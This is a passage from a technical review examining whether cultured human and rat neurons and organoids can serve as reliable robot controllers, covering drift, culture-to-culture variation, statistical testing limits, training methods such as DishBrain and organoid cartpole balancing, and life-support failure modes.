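Drift seems to have reduced accuracy less in a simpler task on a CL1. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, used one culture of human neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Their best session reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 83.3% using electrodes affected by drift. But the setup with the drift-affected electrodes also spread the feedback pulses over many more electrodes. With equally widespread feedback and, apparently, steadier electrodes, accuracy was 87.6%, so drift would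 account for only about four percentage points of the difference. The top figure is the best of 55 sessions, so it is a poor prediction of the next session's accuracy, and the top figure fell to 50.6% with four digits instead of two.

Stimulation itself also changes a living controller, which complicates any attempt to test it. Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, gave two organoids ten pulses a day on days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. They left a third organoid of the same age unstimulated until day 7. On that day the third organoid responded across about 93% of the electrode array, and the other two across about 10%. The first pulse of the day still provoked a strong response in those two, but they could no longer sustain that response over the session. In one of them, the session average fell from about 32,000 extra spikes per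 pulse on day 1 to about 8,500 on day 7.

Only one organoid served as the comparison, so some of this difference could be ordinary variation between organoids. The pulses were also a nominal 100 microamps, far stronger than the 2.5 or so that a CL1 typically delivers. But if the effect also occurs with weaker stimulation, a robot that meets many obstacles in the morning may respond differently in the afternoon because of them.

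### From one month, or one dish, to the next

Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns*, made 963 half-hour recordings of 58 rat cultures over their first five weeks. The time between bursts ranged from 1 to 300 seconds. In dense cultures, a burst lasted about a second when bursting began and less than 200 milliseconds after the twentieth day. After about four weeks, pulses set off bursts less often, although the immediate response to a pulse stayed the same. A decoder that counts spikes for half a second would register that change, but one that counts for 50 milliseconds might not.

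Cultures may not become stable as they mature. Warwick and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that activity appears to stabilise after 30 days, but Wagenaar and colleagues found that burst patterns were still changing at that age. Older cultures can also be less uniform than young ones. *State-Dependent Propagation of Neuronal Sub-Population in Spontaneous Synchronized Bursts* compares recordings of five networks at about 10 days and again at about 21. The bursts in the young networks resembled one another, but those in the older networks varied in size and in how they spread.

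*Early prediction of developing spontaneous activity in cultured neuronal networks* reports that three machine-learning models could predict a neuronal culture's firing rate, bursting and synchrony at days 13 to 18 from its activity at days 6 to 8. This could help a laboratory pick out promising cultures early. The models predict averages, so nobody could use them to work out whether a robot will turn at a particular wall.

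Wagenaar and colleagues also found that cultures from the same batch of cells developed very similarly, while different batches of the same density varied greatly in how fast they developed and what kind of bursts they produced. A controller tested on several dishes from one batch will therefore seem consistent, but it may behave differently with the next batch.

### Copying, replaying and verifying

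Nobody can copy one living culture's parameters into another the way an engineer can load a trained network's weights into a second robot and know that both have the same controller. *Computing with Living Neurons* describes a "knowledge transplant" intended to transfer training from old cultures to their replacements. This might give a new culture a head start, but it would not reproduce the old one's connections.

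Being able to replay a robot's behaviour matters most after an accident. Suppose a robot drives into a table leg. If it has a software controller, an engineer can reproduce the mistake by loading the same weights, feeding in the logged sensor readings and setting the random-number generator to the same starting value (its "seed"). This is routine, though it takes some care because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. If the robot has a living controller, the engineer can run the recorded spikes through the decoder again, which will expose a mistake in the decoder. But the engineer can't replay the tissue's activity to find out why it failed to fire, because repeating the stimulus would test the tissue as it is now rather than as it was during the accident.

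Engineers can test software by running a thousand copies of a program in a thousand simulated robots overnight, faster than real time. They can't speed up living neurons in the same way. Warwick's laboratory typically had about 25 cultures available at once, but testing all 25 would mean testing 25 different controllers rather than 25 copies of one.

Engineers can sometimes verify an artificial network by proving mathematically that no input within a given range will produce a forbidden output. In practice this works for fairly small networks and narrow questions. Engineers can't do this for living tissue because they have no equation to start from, and *b* is only a name for whatever the cells do. They can still verify the programs on either side of the tissue. For example, if the decoder contains only the commands "forward" and "turn right", no pattern of spikes will make it send "reverse".

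A software controller may still behave badly in a situation its designers did not foresee. A network that learned from pictures of dry floors may misjudge a wet one, and perfect replay helps only after the mistake. Software that keeps learning in use can also drift, but its owners can stop the learning and restore an earlier version.

### What a thousand successful trials prove

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability of failure, *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A higher failure rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

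A robot whose tissue drifts during the test might be unable to fail in the first 900 trials, then start to fail 2% of the time as its responses shift. It would still have about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of completing the last 100 trials without a failure. Its average failure rate over all 1,000 trials would be 0.2%, so the bound of 0.3% would be correct for the test. But people will use the robot after the test, when its failure rate is nearly seven times the bound they were given.

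A more careful tester might count only the last 100 trials, because the tissue was in a different condition during earlier ones. The bound is then about 3%, ten times weaker, and it holds only until the tissue changes again. Bursts also break the assumption that trials are independent. If every ten successive trials take place in much the same state of the network, 1,000 trials count as closer to 100 independent ones.

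With the readout that Iannello and colleagues left unchanged, the error rate rose from 26% to 54% overnight. Their task was to tell ten digits apart, which is harder than choosing between "forward" and "turn", so a robot might do much better. But a claimed rate of 0.3% leaves little room for drift. The tester can't simply run more trials, because every trial stimulates the tissue, and the organoids that Nadimi and colleagues stimulated repeatedly had received only 40 pulses before day 7.

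The field does not yet have long tests. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (2026), a roadmap for combining living and artificial computation, proposes a near-term target of 24 hours of continuous closed-loop operation, with drift staying within limits that the experimenters set in advance. It notes that demonstrations of adaptive behaviour have been much shorter, such as 20-minute sessions of game play.

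When a culture dies and the robot gets a new one, even a thousand clean trials on the old culture count as only one observation of how cultures vary. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of cultures are unfit, a tester would need 59 randomly chosen cultures, all of which pass (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). Wagenaar and colleagues followed 58 in their whole study. Cultures from one batch resemble each other, so the number of batches may matter more than the number of cultures. The 30 densest cultures in that study came from eight batches. If eight batches all passed, up to 31% of batches could still be unfit at the same confidence level. The practical alternative is to test each new culture from scratch before it moves anything, and to keep testing it. A software controller doesn't need retesting merely because it is moved to an identical robot.

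## Can the neurons be trained to do a task and keep doing it?

Warwick and colleagues got their robot to turn at walls by searching each culture for a pair of electrodes that already behaved roughly as they wanted. Training instead tries to produce the wanted response in tissue that does not yet give it. A trainer can't adjust synapses one by one, as software engineers adjust weights. They can only stimulate the tissue, let plasticity change it, and find some way to favour the changes that help. Researchers have tried this mostly with simulated bodies or with dishes that had no body, so conclusions about physical robots are largely inference.

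### Stopping the pulses when the response is right

Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom published the simplest training method in 2001. They repeatedly stimulated one spot in a culture of rat neurons and watched a group of neurons elsewhere. When that group fired as they wanted within a 50-millisecond window, they stopped the stimulation. The right response was rare at first, but after several rounds the networks gave it reliably and quickly, according to *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, a later paper on the same effect. Shahaf and Marom had chosen the two sites and the time window, and the networks had grown at random, so the method seemed like it might work for almost any response.

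Marom's explanation was that stimulation keeps changing the connections, so the network passes through one arrangement after another. When the pulses stop, the network stays in the arrangement that produced the right response. Another possible explanation is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. An input spike that sets off an output spike strengthens the connection, but if the pulses continue, the next input spike may arrive soon after the output spike and weaken the connection again. A response that ends the stimulation prevents this weakening, so the culture would come to produce whatever response stops the pulses.

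Other laboratories found the result hard to repeat. le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010), in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, repeated the protocol and saw a significant improvement on average, although it seemed to fail in some experiments. The protocol always changed the network's connections, much more than random stimulation or no stimulation did over a similar period. Evidently, changing the connections is much easier than producing the particular change the trainer wants.

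The method could also train a robot to do the wrong thing. Suppose pulses arrive whenever an obstacle is near and stop when the robot turns away. They will also stop if the robot moves to where its sensor misses the obstacle, and the training would strengthen that response just as well. Software that learns from rewards has the same weakness, though engineers can look for such shortcuts in simulation first.

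### Choosing training pulses by their results

Shahaf and Marom's method can only strengthen a response at one chosen place, which is not enough to steer a body around a room. Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) designed a richer method in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* and first tested it on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons and 50,000 synapses. The network steered an animat that was supposed to stay within a small circle at the centre of its arena. Every five seconds, the software sent the network a sequence of three pulses that depended on which quarter of the arena the animat was in, and the network's response to the last pulse moved the animat.

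If the animat moved outwards, the software trained the network by repeatedly pulsing two electrodes with a fixed delay between them. One was always the electrode that had just produced the wrong movement. The other could be any of 60, and the delay any of 11 values, which gave 660 training patterns for each quarter. Nobody can say in advance which pattern will help, because nobody knows how a network is wired. So the software drew patterns at random from a pool, added a copy of any pattern that improved the next movement, and removed any that made it worse. While the animat was moving inwards, the software sent only random background pulses to hold the connections steady.

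The simulated network learned several associations at once, and it recovered when the experimenters changed how they fed it the animat's position. Chao and colleagues also found that the network could show the same behaviour with different sets of synaptic strengths. So even if someone could map every synapse in a culture, they would have no single correct map to compare the result with.

Bakkum, Chao and Potter applied the approach to living cultures the same year, according to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*. In living tissue, different training patterns worked at different times. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* concludes that experimenters have to keep re-identifying what each pattern does during the experiment. The trainer then becomes a permanent part of the controller. The review of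 self-organized prediction adds that spontaneous bursts can disrupt a learned pattern, and that background stimulation can prevent this disruption. A culture left unstimulated may therefore lose its training.

### Order for a hit, disorder for a miss

Cortical Labs' DishBrain experiment, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), used a different kind of feedback. When the paddle in a game of Pong hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular stimulus. When it missed, they received pulses at unpredictable times and places. The idea comes from the free energy principle, co-author Karl Friston's theory that brains act to keep their inputs predictable. If the theory applies to neurons in a dish, their activity should shift towards hitting the ball, because that makes their inputs more predictable.

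The main comparison covered 399 sessions. Mouse neurons played in 101 and human neurons in 138. The rest were controls: dishes without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a paddle driven by random noise. Rallies were longer in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five only when living cells received information about the ball. The human cultures began significantly worse than the dishes without cells, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a bad start, but they still finished ahead of every control group.

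None of those control groups contained living cells that received the same feedback at moments unrelated to hits and misses. That comparison is needed because the gel improved at Pong. Other experiments in the DishBrain study did indicate that structured feedback helps, but not why. Unpredictable pulses may disturb whatever connections produced the miss, while regular ones leave the useful connections alone or strengthen them. If so, DishBrain's method is similar to Shahaf and Marom's, and the neurons don't need to prefer predictability. Play would improve under either explanation, so the game score can't be used to tell which is right.

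### Balancing a pole

In the most thorough test of training in organoids, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues had mouse organoids balance a virtual pole on a virtual cart, a standard problem in control engineering. They described the work in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a 2024 preprint that became a *Cell Reports* paper in 2026. The pole is unstable, so small errors grow quickly and a controller that does nothing soon fails.

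The group first recorded each organoid's spontaneous activity to find usable neurons. They then stimulated each candidate 50 times to see which other neurons responded, and picked two input neurons and two output neurons with strong direct connections between them. When the pole was upright, each input neuron received about 1.1 pulses per second. At a tilt of 16 degrees, which ended the attempt, one received about 8.9 and the other 0.8. The difference between the firing rates of the two output neurons set the force on the cart, up to 10 newtons in either direction.

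Training happened only between attempts. If the average of the last five attempts was below the average of the last 20, the software gave the organoid 300 milliseconds of rapid pulses through a separate set of training neurons. In the adaptive version, a simple reinforcement learning program chose a pair of these. It kept a value *V* for each training neuron and updated it after every attempt:

*V* ← *V* + 0.3 (*R* − *V*) *E*

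*R* is the number of seconds the pole stayed up. *E* tracks how recently the program chose that neuron, rising by 1 with each use and shrinking to 30% of its previous level with each later attempt. If a neuron with a value of 10 has just received its first training pulse and the pole then stays up for 30 seconds, its value rises to 16. A neuron that also started at 10 but received its single pulse one attempt earlier would rise only to 11.8. The program picks neurons with a probability proportional to their values, so it returns more often to those whose stimulation has preceded good attempts.

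The organoids trained for 15 minutes at a time and then rested for 45. Robbins and colleagues called a 15-minute cycle proficient if its 90th-percentile attempt lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a mark that the best of their simulated random controllers exceeded only 1% of the time. The preprint gives these results for 16 organoids:

| Training signal | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
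| Random, alternating with other conditions | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

The published figures are almost the same. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* gives 2.3% for no feedback, 4.4% for random feedback and 46% for continuous adaptive feedback. The dataset that Robbins (2025) released with the paper lists 19 organoids rather than 16, but the same total of 432 cycles.

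UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) calls the 46% a "winning" rate, but it is the share of cycles that counted as proficient, not the share of attempts in which the organoids kept the pole up. A cycle counts as proficient if about one attempt in ten lasts longer than 20.5 seconds, even if the pole falls sooner in the other nine. In one of the better experiments, performance improved from about 10 seconds to more than 60, but an ordinary feedback program can keep such a pole up indefinitely.

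The 4.4% and 46% figures also come from two different kinds of experiment. A fairer comparison is between the alternating conditions, where adaptive training reached 22.8%, still about five times the rate for random pulses. But the random pulses went to five neurons at a time and the adaptive ones to two, so the benefit may not come entirely from the program's choices. A control group that received pulses to random pairs of neurons would have settled this.

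Drugs provided a more direct test of whether the tissue was responsible for the performance. AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) reports that a combination of NBQX and APV abolished the learning. These drugs block AMPA and NMDA receptors, which carry most excitatory signals between neurons. Santa Cruz Works' *UC Santa Cruz Trains a Mini “Brain” to Play Cartpole* reports that performance recovered once the drugs were washed out. This rules out pulses leaking through the fluid as the explanation, but it is less informative about plasticity. NMDA receptors help synapses to strengthen, but AMPA receptors carry most of the fast signals, and blocking those would also stop an organoid that merely relayed the pole's angle. Blocking NMDA receptors alone would have been a better test of learning, though an imperfect one, because they carry some of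 the signal too.

After the 45 minutes of rest, performance was back at its baseline, and Robbins calls the result short-term learning. If an organoid starts afresh after every rest, it is not obvious why training it in every cycle should double the rate of proficient cycles, as it does in the table. Perhaps some effect of the training persists that the baseline score does not show. Robbins and colleagues did find that good cycles tended to cluster over several hours, which suggests a slow change in the organoid's condition. Alternatively, the experiments with continuous training may have involved better organoids or better-placed electrodes. This could matter because the strength of the direct connections measured beforehand accounted for about 45% of the variation in the best scores.

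The forgetting is a serious limitation for a robot. A machine that learned to keep its balance in the morning might lose the skill while recharging, whereas a program that has learned to balance a pole does it equally well after a month on a disk. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, thinks lasting improvement will probably need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions. He also says the group aims to advance brain research and medicine, not to replace robot controllers with brain tissue.

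### A search through 1,296 settings

How well training works depends heavily on the details of the stimulation, which until recently laboratories mostly chose by experience. In their grid-world study, Zhou and colleagues searched for good settings systematically. An agent in a 6-by-6 grid had to find food by following a simulated smell. The sensor had only three readings, for smell strongest to the left, straight ahead, or in either of the other two directions (right or behind). The encoder turned these readings into slow, medium or fast pulses, all delivered to the same central electrodes. As in DishBrain, the neurons received orderly bursts after a step that earned a reward and random pulses after any other step.

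The group varied six settings, including the pulse frequencies, the current and the pace of play, which gave 1,296 combinations. A first round with 16 cultures reduced these to 64, and a second round with other cultures left 12 that consistently did better than random spikes or replayed spontaneous activity. All 12 used the strongest current tested, 2.5 microamps. The whole study used 26 cultures and took more than 4,000 hours.

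The sensor has three readings, each with one right action, so a culture acting at random would be right a third of the time. In the best 1% of configurations, the share of right actions in each of the five episodes was 39%, 33%, 36%, 39% and 53%. Nearly all the improvement came in the last episode, so a few more episodes would have been very informative. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the meanings of "left" and "right" in the recordings, about two-thirds of the upward trend remained. The cultures had mainly become better at going forward at the right moment and learned much less about which way to turn.

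The worst 1% got worse over the course of training. They chose the right action 21% of the time in the first episode, already below chance, and only 16% by the fifth. Dishes without cells showed no such decline. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as real adaptation that didn't suit the task. They picked the best and worst groups by score from the same experiments, which probably exaggerates the gap between them. Even so, training a living controller with the wrong settings may make the robot perform worse than it did before.

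The study also compared the cultures with a deep Q-network, a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. With the same small number of interactions, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the program in a single episode of 150 steps, and 1.25 times as much in five episodes of 30 steps. The program needed at least four times as many episodes to match them. This is evidence that selected cultures can adapt faster than one kind of learning software when experience is scarce.

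This result is not evidence that neurons are better controllers. Deep Q-networks are known for needing a lot of data, and here the program could use each experience only once. With 200 times as many episodes, it reached about 75% of the maximum possible score. A three-line program that turns towards the smell and otherwise goes forward would need no training. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out rule-based methods to compare how the two systems learn. The count of 150 steps also omits the earlier search, which took thousands of hours with cultures and covered about 9,500 settings for the program.

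With the best settings, each step took two or four seconds and the feedback after it lasted twice as long, so each move took six or twelve seconds, far too slow for a robot approaching a wall. A robot could act faster if its owner turned the feedback off after training, but nobody knows how long the behaviour would last without it. The cultures did better with short episodes and two-minute rests than with one long episode. However, two minutes is too short to say much about retention, and Zhou and colleagues avoid the word "memory". They also note that trials were only two minutes apart, so effects of earlier settings may have carried over.

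### Warnings the tissue may learn to ignore

A culture that can stop a stimulus by acting may learn the action. In *Neural Autopoiesis*, Masumori and colleagues (2020) studied embodied cultures, whose activity moved a body that in turn affected the stimulation they received. When a culture could not learn an action that avoided the stimulus, the stimulus tended to trigger fewer and fewer spikes. Simulated networks with spike-timing-dependent plasticity showed the same decline. A plausible reason is that an input that arrives regardless of what the receiving neurons do will often arrive just after they have fired, and that order weakens the connection.

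This matters a great deal if a warning reaches the robot's motors only through the tissue, because the robot would become least responsive to the warnings it had received most often without being able to end them. For example, an encoder might send pulses to one electrode whenever a person comes close, and a decoder might stop the wheels when the response reaches 12 spikes. In a corridor where people walk past all day, nothing the robot does makes the warnings stop. If the response shrinks from 18 spikes to 10, the robot will no longer stop for anyone, even though the sensor and encoder still work and no fault appears in the log.

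Cultures may respond less over time to a stimulus they can't control, but nobody has shown this on a robot with a safety function. The organoids that Nadimi and colleagues stimulated repeatedly also responded less by the seventh day, though exhaustion or damage could explain that too. Regular test pulses could check that the response is still strong, but the culture can't control a pulse delivered while the robot is parked, so frequent testing might weaken the response. A warning sent straight from the sensor to the brakes avoids this problem.

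A learning program can also learn to ignore an input if using it never improved the reward, but its engineers can detect this by testing a copy with learning turned off.

### Whose goal is it?

Several of these studies describe their results as goal-directed, a term that has a stricter meaning in the study of animal behaviour. According to *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, an action traditionally counts as goal-directed only if it depends on how much the animal currently values the outcome and on the causal link between the action and that outcome. Experimenters test the first condition by making one reward less attractive, for example by letting a rat eat its fill of one food. They then check whether the rat immediately favours the lever that used to deliver a different reward, while neither lever delivers anything.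 They test the second condition by breaking the link between an action and its reward.

It is unclear how the first test could be applied to the organoids. Only the program that chooses the training pulses evaluates how long the pole stays up. If Robbins changed that program to reward a pole that leaned five degrees to the left, the change would not affect the organoid until the next training pulse. The second test is more practical, since an experimenter could deliver the same pulses regardless of how each attempt went. If the improvement disappeared, it would show that training depended on the link between performance and pulses, but not that the tissue represented a goal. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who did not take part in the study, described the organoids as having "no goals to pursue".

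The better results do meet a looser standard. *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks* defines learning as a change in behaviour that brings growing success in a task fixed in advance, and the task can be entirely the experimenter's. By that definition the pole-balancing organoids learned, at least for a quarter of an hour, even though the goal came from the people who wrote the software.

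A handler can rely on a trained dog wanting its reward, and the dog will often find another route when the usual one is blocked. There is no evidence that a trained culture would do that. Training alters the culture's responses to particular pulses, and if the robot's task changes, someone has to train the culture again.

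## Which failures are specific to a living controller?

A trained culture is useful only while it is alive. An ordinary robot computer that loses power or cooling shuts down and later restarts with the same program. Neurons can't survive long without life support, and when it fails, their activity usually changes before it stops. During that time, the decoder keeps turning the altered activity into commands.

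The evidence about these changes comes mostly from cultures and brain slices with no robot attached. The table's entries for effects on a robot are inferences from how decoders work, and the time scales are rough.

| Cause | Time scale | Warning sign | Likely effect on the robot | Closest software equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of oxygen | Seconds to minutes | Firing falls, or surges and then falls | Possibly a burst of movement, then no response | Power failure, without the surge |
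| Loss of heat | Minutes to hours | Falling temperature, shifted spike timing | Late or missed responses | A computer outside its temperature range |
| Loss of nutrients | Hours to days | Low flow, rising acidity | Gradual loss of response | A battery running down |
| Evaporation | Hours to days | Falling fluid level | Altered responses, wrong commands | None |
| Infection | Often a day or two | Cloudy or discoloured fluid | Little at first, then silence | Malware, but an engineer can erase that |
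| Seizure-like firing | Seconds to minutes | Electrodes firing in step | A false or repeated command | A runaway feedback loop |
| Ageing and overgrowth | Weeks to months | Pulses need more current | Weak signals stop getting through | A worn sensor |
| Detachment | Instant or gradual | Electrodes fall silent | Some commands disappear | A loose connector |
| Damage from stimulation | Minutes to weeks | Changed electrode resistance | Weaker or missing responses | None in normal use |
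| Vibration and transport | During the journey | Bubbles, electrical noise | False or missing spikes | A loose connector |

### Life support and lifespan

Even small pieces of living tissue need a lot of equipment, as FinalSpark's system shows. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes arrays that each hold four organoids on a porous membrane above a chamber of 170 microlitres, or three to four drops. A pump sends medium, the nutrient fluid, through the chamber at 15 microlitres a minute, enough to refill it about every 11 minutes. A second circuit regularly replaces some of the used medium with fresh medium from a fridge.

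Sensors record the flow, temperature, humidity, pressure, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The system also logs every opening of the incubator door, because this strongly affects the measurements. A camera under each array can show dying tissue, contamination or an organoid that the flow has pushed out of place, and a dye in the medium changes colour with acidity. The camera software alerts an operator to bubbles and overflowing medium, but someone has to look for the other problems or write a program to detect them.

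The CL1's built-in life support includes waste filters, temperature control, gas mixing and pumps, according to Kagan in Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*. *Design and Creation of a Perfusion Circuit for Advanced Long-term Neuromodulation*, a Cortical Labs poster by Doherty, Azadi and colleagues, describes a similar system that held the culture at 37.5 °C and needed new medium only every two weeks. Neurons inside it played Pong for 18 hours. Cortical Labs' product page, *Introducing the CL1*, advertises a touchscreen that shows the system's status, but it gives no figure for how long the neurons would survive a power cut or a stopped pump.

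The consequences of a stopped pump probably depend on the design. Only a thin film of fluid separates FinalSpark's organoids from the incubator's air, so they would lose fresh nutrients and waste removal first. In the Cortical Labs circuit, a cap encloses the culture and the medium carries the oxygen, so a stopped pump would also cut off oxygen. Fresh nutrients are less urgent in an ordinary dish. Maurer, Fassbind and colleagues (2026), who describe an automated incubator in *Inkube*, replaced half the medium in their cultures every three or four days.

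A power cut also stops the heating and gas control. Doherty and colleagues say the main challenge for such systems is keeping neurons alive outside an incubator for more than three or four hours. The robot could be affected sooner. Maurer and colleagues found that cooling a culture by only 1.5 °C significantly changed the delay between spikes, which could cause errors in a decoder that relies on precise spike timing.

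The tissue eventually dies even if nothing breaks. FinalSpark's first organoids lasted a few hours on the electrodes. By 2024, Jordan and colleagues reported up to 100 days "in best cases", while Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* gave about 100 days as the average. The BBC's later *Scientists grow mini human brains to power computers* put the limit at four months.

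The average over the platform's whole history must be much lower than 100 days. In four years, FinalSpark replaced the organoids on its arrays more than 250 times. Even if all four arrays ran throughout, each set stayed in place no more than about 23 days on average. That figure includes early organoids that died within hours, and perhaps some healthy ones replaced for other reasons. The same kind of organoid can live for years in a gently shaken dish, so age alone does not explain the short lives on the electrodes.

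Cortical Labs says the neurons in its CL1 can live for up to six months. *A novel perfusion circuit enabling long-term in-vitro electrophysiological analysis and neuromodulation* (Azadi, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) reports keeping cultures for longer than that, and according to All About Industries, some cells have survived for a year. Potter's cultures in sealed dishes lasted much longer than any of these, at up to two years. Even at two years each, a robot with a ten-year working life would need at least five living controllers.

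### Why firing may surge before silence

FinalSpark's co-founder Fred Jordan told the BBC that in "a few events" an organoid's activity rose very fast in the last minutes or tens of seconds before it died. He estimated that the company had recorded 1,000 or 2,000 deaths in five years, so these surges seem to be rare, unless many went unnoticed. He gave no firing rates and did not say what had killed the organoids.

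Research on oxygen-starved brains suggests an explanation. *Between life and death* (Charpier, 2023) reviews what happens to neurons in the minutes after their oxygen supply fails. At first, calcium builds up inside them and synapses release more neurotransmitter, including glutamate, which excites other neurons. In rats, fast brain activity surges within about 10 to 35 seconds. Crayfish neurons deprived of oxygen fired faster for the first few minutes and fell silent after five to ten minutes.

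Neurons deprived of oxygen fall silent as they run out of ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy. Low ATP opens channels that let potassium out of the neuron, which makes it harder to excite, and the synapses begin to fail. Rat brains reach this stage after 30 to 60 seconds. The neurons are still alive and can recover if oxygen returns.

If oxygen doesn't return, the molecular pumps that maintain the voltage across each neuron's membrane fail. Potassium builds up outside the cells and makes them more likely to fire. In a slice of rat brain, this set off a last burst of spikes before the voltage collapsed and the neuron could no longer fire. The collapse occurs 50 to 120 seconds after oxygen loss in living rodents and after 1 to 12 minutes in slices. Oxygen-starved tissue can therefore have two surges of firing, one before it first goes silent and one at the collapse.

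Flat cultures may behave differently. Charpier notes that nobody has seen the "wave of death", the brain wave that accompanies the collapse, in cell cultures. *Progression of Neuronal Damage in an In Vitro Model* describes 21 cultures kept at very low oxygen for 6 to 48 hours. Their average firing rate dropped immediately in every experiment, but in four experiments a few electrodes became so active that they dominated the average. This would be a problem for any decoder that averages across electrodes, because a few could produce a command while the rest of the dish was going quiet.

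The way the supply fails may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Leptin Counteracts the Hypoxia-Induced Inhibition of Spontaneously Firing Hippocampal Neurons*, a lasting shortage of oxygen makes cultured neurons fire less, while a sudden loss of both oxygen and glucose briefly makes neurons fire more. A slow leak in a gas line might therefore just quieten a culture, while sudden failure of a pump supplying both oxygen and glucose might cause a surge in firing.

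A surge in firing could make a robot speed up as its tissue dies. Suppose the decoder sets the speed in proportion to the firing rate *r*, with *v* = 0.01*r* metres per second. At a normal 20 spikes a second, the robot moves at 0.2 metres per second. If the dying tissue reaches 100 spikes a second for half a minute, the robot moves at 1 metre per second and covers 30 metres before it stops. This example is inferred from the decoder's rule using invented numbers, and no one has reported it in a real robot. Under the graphene robot's rule, the same surge would trigger the avoidance manoeuvre. Failing electronics can also command full speed, for instance when an output sticks at its maximum, but running low on power does not normally make a program drive its robot faster.

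Neurons that resume firing after a collapse may still be in danger. Gainutdinov, Juzekaeva and colleagues (2023), in *Anoxic spreading depolarization in the neonatal rat cortex in vitro*, deprived slices from young rats of oxygen and glucose. After the first collapse, most of the immature neurons regained the ability to fire for up to tens of minutes, then lost it permanently. Organoids are also immature, so they might do the same. If they do, a supervisor program that restarts the robot as soon as spikes return would hand control to tissue that is about to die.

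A culture that has stopped firing may still be alive. In the ten cultures described in *The Association between Hypoxia-Induced Low Activity and Apoptosis*, firing dropped quickly when oxygen ran short, but very few cells died during the first hours. Restoring oxygen after 24 hours of shortage did not bring the firing back. The cultures in *Progression of Neuronal Damage in an In Vitro Model* recovered completely after 6 or 12 hours of low oxygen, so an operator may have half a day to rescue a silent culture.

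### Faults that develop in the dish

When medium evaporates, the water leaves and the salts stay behind. If a culture in one millilitre of medium loses 50 microlitres of water, everything dissolved in it becomes about 5% more concentrated. Maurer and colleagues found that evaporation altered how neurons spiked. Their incubator measures the fluid's level by bouncing a laser off its surface, and adds pure water in 2-microlitre doses when the level drops. Fresh medium would be the wrong remedy because it would add more salt.

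The incubator has one syringe pump for four cultures. Exchanging 50 microlitres in one dish takes about four minutes, during which the pump can't top up the other three. That delay hardly matters, but if the pump jammed, all four cultures would dry out.

Feeding can also disturb the recording. Active pumping raised the typical electrical noise on the electrodes from about 2.3 to 7.6 microvolts. If a decoder used a fixed spike threshold of six times the quiet noise, that threshold would be less than twice the noise during pumping. The decoder would then mistake noise for many spikes, and the robot might twitch whenever its neurons were fed. FinalSpark's software avoids this by updating its threshold every three seconds, but a threshold raised to match the noise will miss some small real spikes.

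Infection is a constant risk because the warm, nutritious medium suits bacteria and fungi as well as neurons. The microbes compete with the neurons for nutrients and can turn the medium cloudy or acidic, often within a day or two. Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) note in *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* that researchers usually change the medium by hand in sterile cabinets, and that membranes designed to reduce infection and evaporation are not widely used. The neurons' spikes may look normal at first, so a camera or an acidity sensor can reveal an infection before the decoder does. If several cultures share circulating medium, it can carry an infection to all of them.

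Seizure-like firing lasts longer and is more intense than an ordinary network burst. The medium can cause it. Magnesium partly blocks NMDA receptors, so removing magnesium from the medium is a standard way to provoke such firing in the laboratory. During an episode, nearly every electrode picks up a surge at once. A decoder that adds up all the spikes will output a strong command, and one that compares regions of the dish may output an almost arbitrary direction. The network may then respond weakly for a while, as after an ordinary burst.

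Even the response to a much milder disturbance can be hard to explain. When a BBC reporter pressed a key several times in quick succession to stimulate a FinalSpark organoid, the organoid stopped responding, then produced a short burst of activity. Jordan said there was a lot the company still didn't understand about what organoids do and why.

Ageing causes slower failures. Without blood vessels, an organoid takes in oxygen and nutrients only through its surface, so its centre can starve if it grows too large. Jordan and colleagues also found that the minimum current needed to provoke spikes rises over an organoid's life. They suspect that supporting cells gradually wrap around the electrodes. A robot whose encoder always sends the same current would respond less reliably as its tissue aged.

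If the neurons became harder to stimulate, the controller would lose the weakest signals first. In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) found that pulses below 4 microamps rarely provoked spikes, and their encoder used currents from 4 to 20 microamps. If the minimum rose to 6 microamps, the neurons would stop responding to touches encoded at 4 or 5 microamps but would still respond to stronger signals, so a test that used only strong pulses would miss the problem.

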